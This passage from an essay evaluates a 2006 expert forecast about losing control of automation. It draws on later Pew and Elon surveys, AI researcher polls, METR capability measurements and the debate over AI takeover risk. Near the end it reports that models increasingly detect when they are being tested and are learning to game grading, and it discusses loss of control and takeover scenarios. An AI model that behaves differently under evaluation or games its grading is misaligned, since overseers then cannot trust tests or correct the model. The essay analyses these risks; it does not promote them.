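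The review's summary also misdates two findings. It assigns the result on English, a prediction 57% rejected, to the 2011 survey, but Anderson and Rainie published it in 2006 alongside the result on autonomous technology. It dates the finding that 72% expected more responsive institutions to 2005–06, but that finding comes from Pew Research Center's *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future*, published in 2010. The review's detailed sections give both dates correctly. The review also reports that 81% of experts expected the internet to enhance human intelligence, while Anderson and Rainie (2010) gave 76% in their overview. The two figures may cover different groups of respondents.

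Carr's view came closest to the 2006 statement, although he was discussing the internet, not autonomous systems. He used the historian Thomas Hughes's term "technological momentum" and told Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center that once a technology is deeply embedded in a society, it becomes "very difficult if not impossible to back up". He thought people could still make some useful changes, such as rethinking computers in education, but could not undo the internet's basic effect on their lives.

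### Who was right?

Carr's argument suggests that the best case for the 42% is about dependence rather than disasters. Michigan could turn off automatic fraud findings in 2015, but it could not turn off MiDAS, the system that ran its unemployment benefits. MiDAS was still in use when the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced a successor in *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022). The changeover began only in 2026. During the switch, people could not use their online accounts, visit an office or phone the agency, according to its notice *UIA services, including MiWAM, will be unavailable Feb. 19-22* (2026). Only the tax functions went live then, with benefits to follow later in the year, according to the agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update*.

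A dependency that takes more than ten years to reverse is serious, and agencies like Michigan's can easily develop one without deciding to. Reversing it was expensive but possible. Michigan depended on the system to keep records and pay people, which any unemployment office must do whether or not it automates decisions. The state removed the dangerous part, the automated decisions, years before it replaced the rest.

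People intervened in all five cases, which supports the 54% who disagreed with the scenario. They stopped the fraud findings, cancelled trades, rebuilt networks, grounded an aircraft and dropped a prosecution. Sean Mead had predicted roughly this response, although he expected safeguards to follow the first damage, and the 737 MAX was grounded only after a second crash. The interventions also depended on the harm being visible. In Michigan, the harm was spread across thousands of households, each with its own letter, and it lasted the longest.

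Judging by the record to the end of 2020, the statement as written had not come true, and the respondents who disagreed with it were closer to right. The first claim had come true, since software was making important decisions without anyone monitoring them. The second and third were true of particular systems for a time, which is more than many sceptics had conceded. The fourth was false in every case examined here, although a search of known failures could not rule out a danger that nobody had yet recognised.

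## How later surveys and today's AI systems bear on the question

Pew and Elon kept surveying experts after 2006 and changed how respondents could answer. The new formats fixed some of the problems with the 2006 question, but no single format fixed them all.

### From "agree" to a choice between opposites

In the survey that ran from December 2007 to March 2008, respondents could "mostly agree" or "mostly disagree" with eight statements about 2020. "Mostly" helped people who accepted nearly all of a statement, but the answers still didn't show which idea they had rejected. Anderson and Rainie (2008), in *The Future of the Internet III*, admitted to "trying to pack several ideas into each scenario". For the 2006 statement, these options could even have inflated agreement, since someone who accepted everything except the irreversibility could have "mostly" agreed.

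None of the eight statements was about losing control. Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008) reports that agreement among the experts ranged from 31% to 78%, a much wider spread than the 42% to 58% of 2006. The difference may be due to the new wording or to easier topics, such as whether most people would go online by phone.

The 2008 survey also reported separate results for 578 experts and for all 1,196 respondents. Most of the other respondents came through Pew's mailing list. Agreement among the experts was never more than four points from agreement in the full sample, so the experts and the other respondents differed by roughly eight points at most. This is mildly reassuring about the 2006 survey, when Pew combined the two groups.

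In the survey published in 2010, Pew Research Center replaced the statements with ten "tension pairs", each offering two opposite versions of 2020, and asked people to pick the likelier one. This was an improvement because people who disagreed with a statement in 2006 had not said what they expected instead. However, the options still combined several claims. One predicted that people would become smarter and make better choices, and added that Nicholas Carr was wrong. Of the 371 long-standing experts, 81% chose this option, as did 76% of all 895 respondents, which is why the organisers later gave two different figures for this question.

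Many respondents wrote that both outcomes in a pair were partly likely, or that the outcome they expected was not an option. Others answered with their hopes. Many of the 61% who chose a future with few restrictions on online information explained that they hoped for it but did not necessarily expect it. A forecast that mixes hopes with expectations is hard to use, and respondents mixed them again when Pew and Elon returned to the subject of control.

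### The 2023 canvass on human agency

The closest successor to the 2006 statement came from another survey without a random sample. In the summer of 2022, 540 people answered whether, by 2035, smart machines, bots and AI systems would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reported that 56% said no and 44% said yes.

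Pew emailed more than 10,000 invitations, and people could again pass the link on. In its account of the method, Pew wrote that the 44% "hope or expect" that people will have easy control, so that group may include some who hoped for this outcome but did not expect it.

This question is much shorter than the 2006 statement but still ambiguous. Stephen Downes, who took part, pointed out in a blog post, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), that it could mean such technology is possible, some of it will exist, or most technology will be like that. He expected controllable technology to exist but doubted that people would be using it. Control also depends on more than design, as Leigh Estabrook's example of the airline agent showed.

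The difference between the 42% who agreed in 2006 and the 56% who answered no in 2022 does not establish that experts became more pessimistic. The horizons were about equally long, but the first ended in 2020 and the second in 2035, and the respondents were mostly different people. The most important difference is the wording, because agreeing in 2006 meant expecting dangers that nobody could reverse, while answering no in 2022 required only expecting machines that were awkward to control. Someone whose views never changed could easily have rejected the first statement and still answered no to the second question, so the figure could have gone up even while experts were becoming less worried.

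Some people answered both surveys, and their views did not all shift in the same direction. Marc Rotenberg, who had feared losing control over "architectures of surveillance", later expected laws requiring human oversight, and wrote that systems falling short of them "will be shut down". Alejandro Pisanty, who had joked about hydraulic steering, later thought companies and governments would leave citizens very little influence. Two people are too few to establish a trend, and the question had changed, but following the same people over time would be a better way to look for a trend than comparing the totals.

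Respondents' reasons had changed less than the survey format. Those who answered no mostly cited powerful owners with little incentive to share control, users who prefer convenience, and systems too complex for ordinary people to direct. Those who answered yes trusted regulation, new social norms and the market. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought people would be asking "which humans are in control", which was already the main worry of many anonymous respondents in 2006.

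The press again exaggerated the result. MediaPost's *The future of human agency give or take 12 years* reported that 56% did not believe humans would still be in control of key decisions by 2030. The article got the date wrong, and it left out that the question was about whether systems would be designed to let humans control them easily.

### Elon's newest canvass

Elon's centre, now called Imagining the Digital Future, ran its latest expert canvass from December 2025 to February 2026. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reported that 56% of respondents expected AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. The 2023 figure was also 56%, but the match is a coincidence.

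| Answers collected | Respondents | What they judged | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 742 | Automation leads to dangers that people recognise too late to reverse | 2020 | 42% agreed |
| 2022 | 540 | Design lets people easily control most technology-aided decisions | 2035 | 56% said no |
| 2025–26 | 386, with about 330–360 per question | How much of human activity AI will influence, guide or control | Whenever the respondent expected AI's role to grow significantly | 56% said most or nearly all |

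The graded answers are an improvement. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* shows that 19% expected AI to play such roles in nearly all activities, 37% in most, 24% in about half and 17% in some. But "influence, guide or control" still combines different claims, as the older question did. A weather forecast influences a farmer without controlling anything, so even the 19% may not have expected people to lose control.

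The date also varied from person to person, because each respondent first said when AI would start to play a significantly larger role and then described that time. Most (82%) said within ten years. Another 13% said ten to twenty years, which the executive summary misreports as 20 to 30.

Anderson and Rainie wrote that the experts worried most about the loss of human agency. They drew this conclusion from the essays, which they sorted into themes with some help from AI language models, and it is a judgment about emphasis rather than a count. Rotenberg contributed again, and this time argued for outright bans because some harms are "systemic and irreversible once entrenched" (quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). This is close to the fourth claim of the 2006 statement, but Rotenberg used it as a reason to act early enough to prevent such harms.

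Elon has also polled the general public. For a July 2025 poll, the polling firm SSRS questioned 1,005 US adults from a randomly selected panel, so the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025) could report a margin of error of ±3.5 percentage points. The sampling is better, but the public has no special knowledge of how AI systems will behave.

### Asking AI researchers for probabilities

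The AI Impacts survey of autumn 2023 avoided two of the main faults of the 2006 survey. Katja Grace and colleagues, who published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), invited researchers who had published at leading AI venues, a population outsiders can list, and asked them for probabilities. About 15% of those invited, or 2,778 people, took part.

One group's median estimate was a 10% chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. These outcomes are far more extreme than the one in the 2006 statement.

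Another group, chosen at random from the same respondents, estimated the chance that AI advances would cause the same outcome for any reason at all. Their median was 5%. Taken together, the answers don't make sense, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

P(catastrophe through loss of control) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI for any reason).

The groups were separate, so no single person contradicted themselves. Presumably, mentioning a specific cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the full automation of all occupations at 2116. Numerical answers show how confident people are, but not whether their confidence is well founded, and with a response rate of 15%, self-selection could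 have strongly affected the results.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, goes further by repeatedly surveying the same experts, mostly on questions whose answers anyone can check by a set date. This would fix the problem of comparing 42% with 56%. Loss of control doesn't fit the format well, though, because someone would first have to define it precisely enough to judge whether it had happened.

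A July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign-policy experts, reported in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, found that almost all of them thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI, and that AI companies were already gaining power relative to the public sector. These experts know governments better than they know AI systems, so their answers are most useful as evidence against David Clark's 2006 assurance that society would keep its ability to regulate.

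### What AI systems can do

By 2026 researchers could also measure AI systems directly. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, uses a "time horizon". As Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains, researchers first record how long skilled people take over each of many tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance reaches a chosen level, usually 50%. METR's original analysis used a curve of this form, where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls:

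P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When a task's length *t* equals the model's horizon *h*, the chance of success is one half. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. If β were 1, for example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of just under 7 hours. These hours measure how long the task takes a person, and a model may finish much sooner.

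In March 2025 the leading time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The growth rate is more certain than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that size, the true figure for the 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

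This is the closest thing yet to the J-curve in the 2006 statement, but it came too late to make a forecast about 2020 correct. It also covers mostly software work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

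### What people let them do

A time horizon measures capability, but the damage a system can do also depends on how much authority people give it. In Michigan, simple software did a lot of damage because it had enough authority.

People are now delegating authority to much more capable software than the agents of 2006, which sorted a person's email. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. In October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

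An AI agent that buys something without asking first has made a decision with no direct human input, which is a small-scale example of the first claim in the 2006 statement. The user can still disconnect the account, so they have delegated control rather than lost it, even if the purchase is hard to undo. Dependence on AI is harder to end. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reported that 39% of the US adults who used language models said in Elon's May 2026 poll that they were growing too dependent on them for answers. This is their own impression, and most of them could presumably stop if they had to.

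### Whether anyone is losing control

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This is close to the strict reading of the 2006 statement, but avoids the old confusion about whose control is meant. The experts judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. If METR's doubling time held all year, the time horizon grew about sixfold between February and November, so this judgment may already be out of date.

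They also found that models had become more likely to detect when someone was testing them, so testers could miss dangerous abilities until after release. That bears directly on the 2006 claim that people would recognise the dangers too late.

In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR likewise plans separate research on the abilities that could lead to loss of control, the risk of losing control, and the monitoring of AI behaviour. A longer time horizon therefore makes loss of control more feasible, but does not show that any system would resist correction or that its operators would fail to notice.

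Human control matters most in AI research, because AI systems that do more of this research could make their successors more capable faster than people can check them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz thought that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away.

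Anthropic's staff could still slow or stop the work, so a doubling of speed isn't a loss of control either. The limits on what outsiders can see are a bigger concern. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but outsiders can't fully check them. That secrecy weakens Sean Mead's hope that the first damage would provoke an immune response.

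Experts who look at the same systems disagree about what comes next. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's warning has a deadline, but "high" could mean 10% or 60%, so it is imprecise in the same way as an "agree" answer in 2006.

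The same month, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's failed test designs are consistent with that gap, although its results on hard-to-score tasks are improving too.

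The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Hospitals and tax offices may take years to reorganise around AI, as Michigan took years to replace one computer system, and that would slow most effects on daily life. A takeover that began inside an AI company wouldn't have to wait for those changes. The disagreement is largely about whether skill at tasks with checkable results will carry over to long, messy plans in the real world, and whether AI companies will give their own systems authority faster than they learn to supervise them. The evidence so far makes Christiano's scenario worth preparing for, but doesn't show that the scenario has begun.

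### The dates from 2006

Seth Finkelstein's joke that the "AI bogeyman" is always about 20 years away held up for 2020 and for a while afterwards. In 2023 Pew Research Center published a comment by David Barnhizer, a law professor, who said various futurists expected AI systems to take significant control possibly by 2035, but most likely 15 or 20 years after that. "Always" was too strong, though, because Christiano's warning, made 20 years after Finkelstein wrote, is about the next three years.

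Simon Woodside's forecast that "true AI" would arrive between 2056 and 2106 now looks too late if the term means doing most intellectual work as well as people do. Even in 2023, surveyed AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, nine years before Woodside's range begins. Since then, AI systems have progressed from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a person days. These measurements don't bear on the forecast if true AI has to be conscious.

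Paul Saffo feared that sometime after 2020 machines would become intelligent, evolve rapidly and keep people as pets. The prediction of intelligent machines has largely come true. Their rapid evolution has arguably started, though people still run the process, and there is no sign of machines keeping people as pets. Saffo's emphasis seems to have shifted from machines as captors to the managers of the machines. In a comment that Pew Research Center published in 2023, he warned that "those who manage our synthetic intelligences" would grant people "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity".

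The anonymous respondent who expected autonomous technology to become a problem around 2030 may have made the best guess. Christiano's three-year period ends in November 2029, close to that date.
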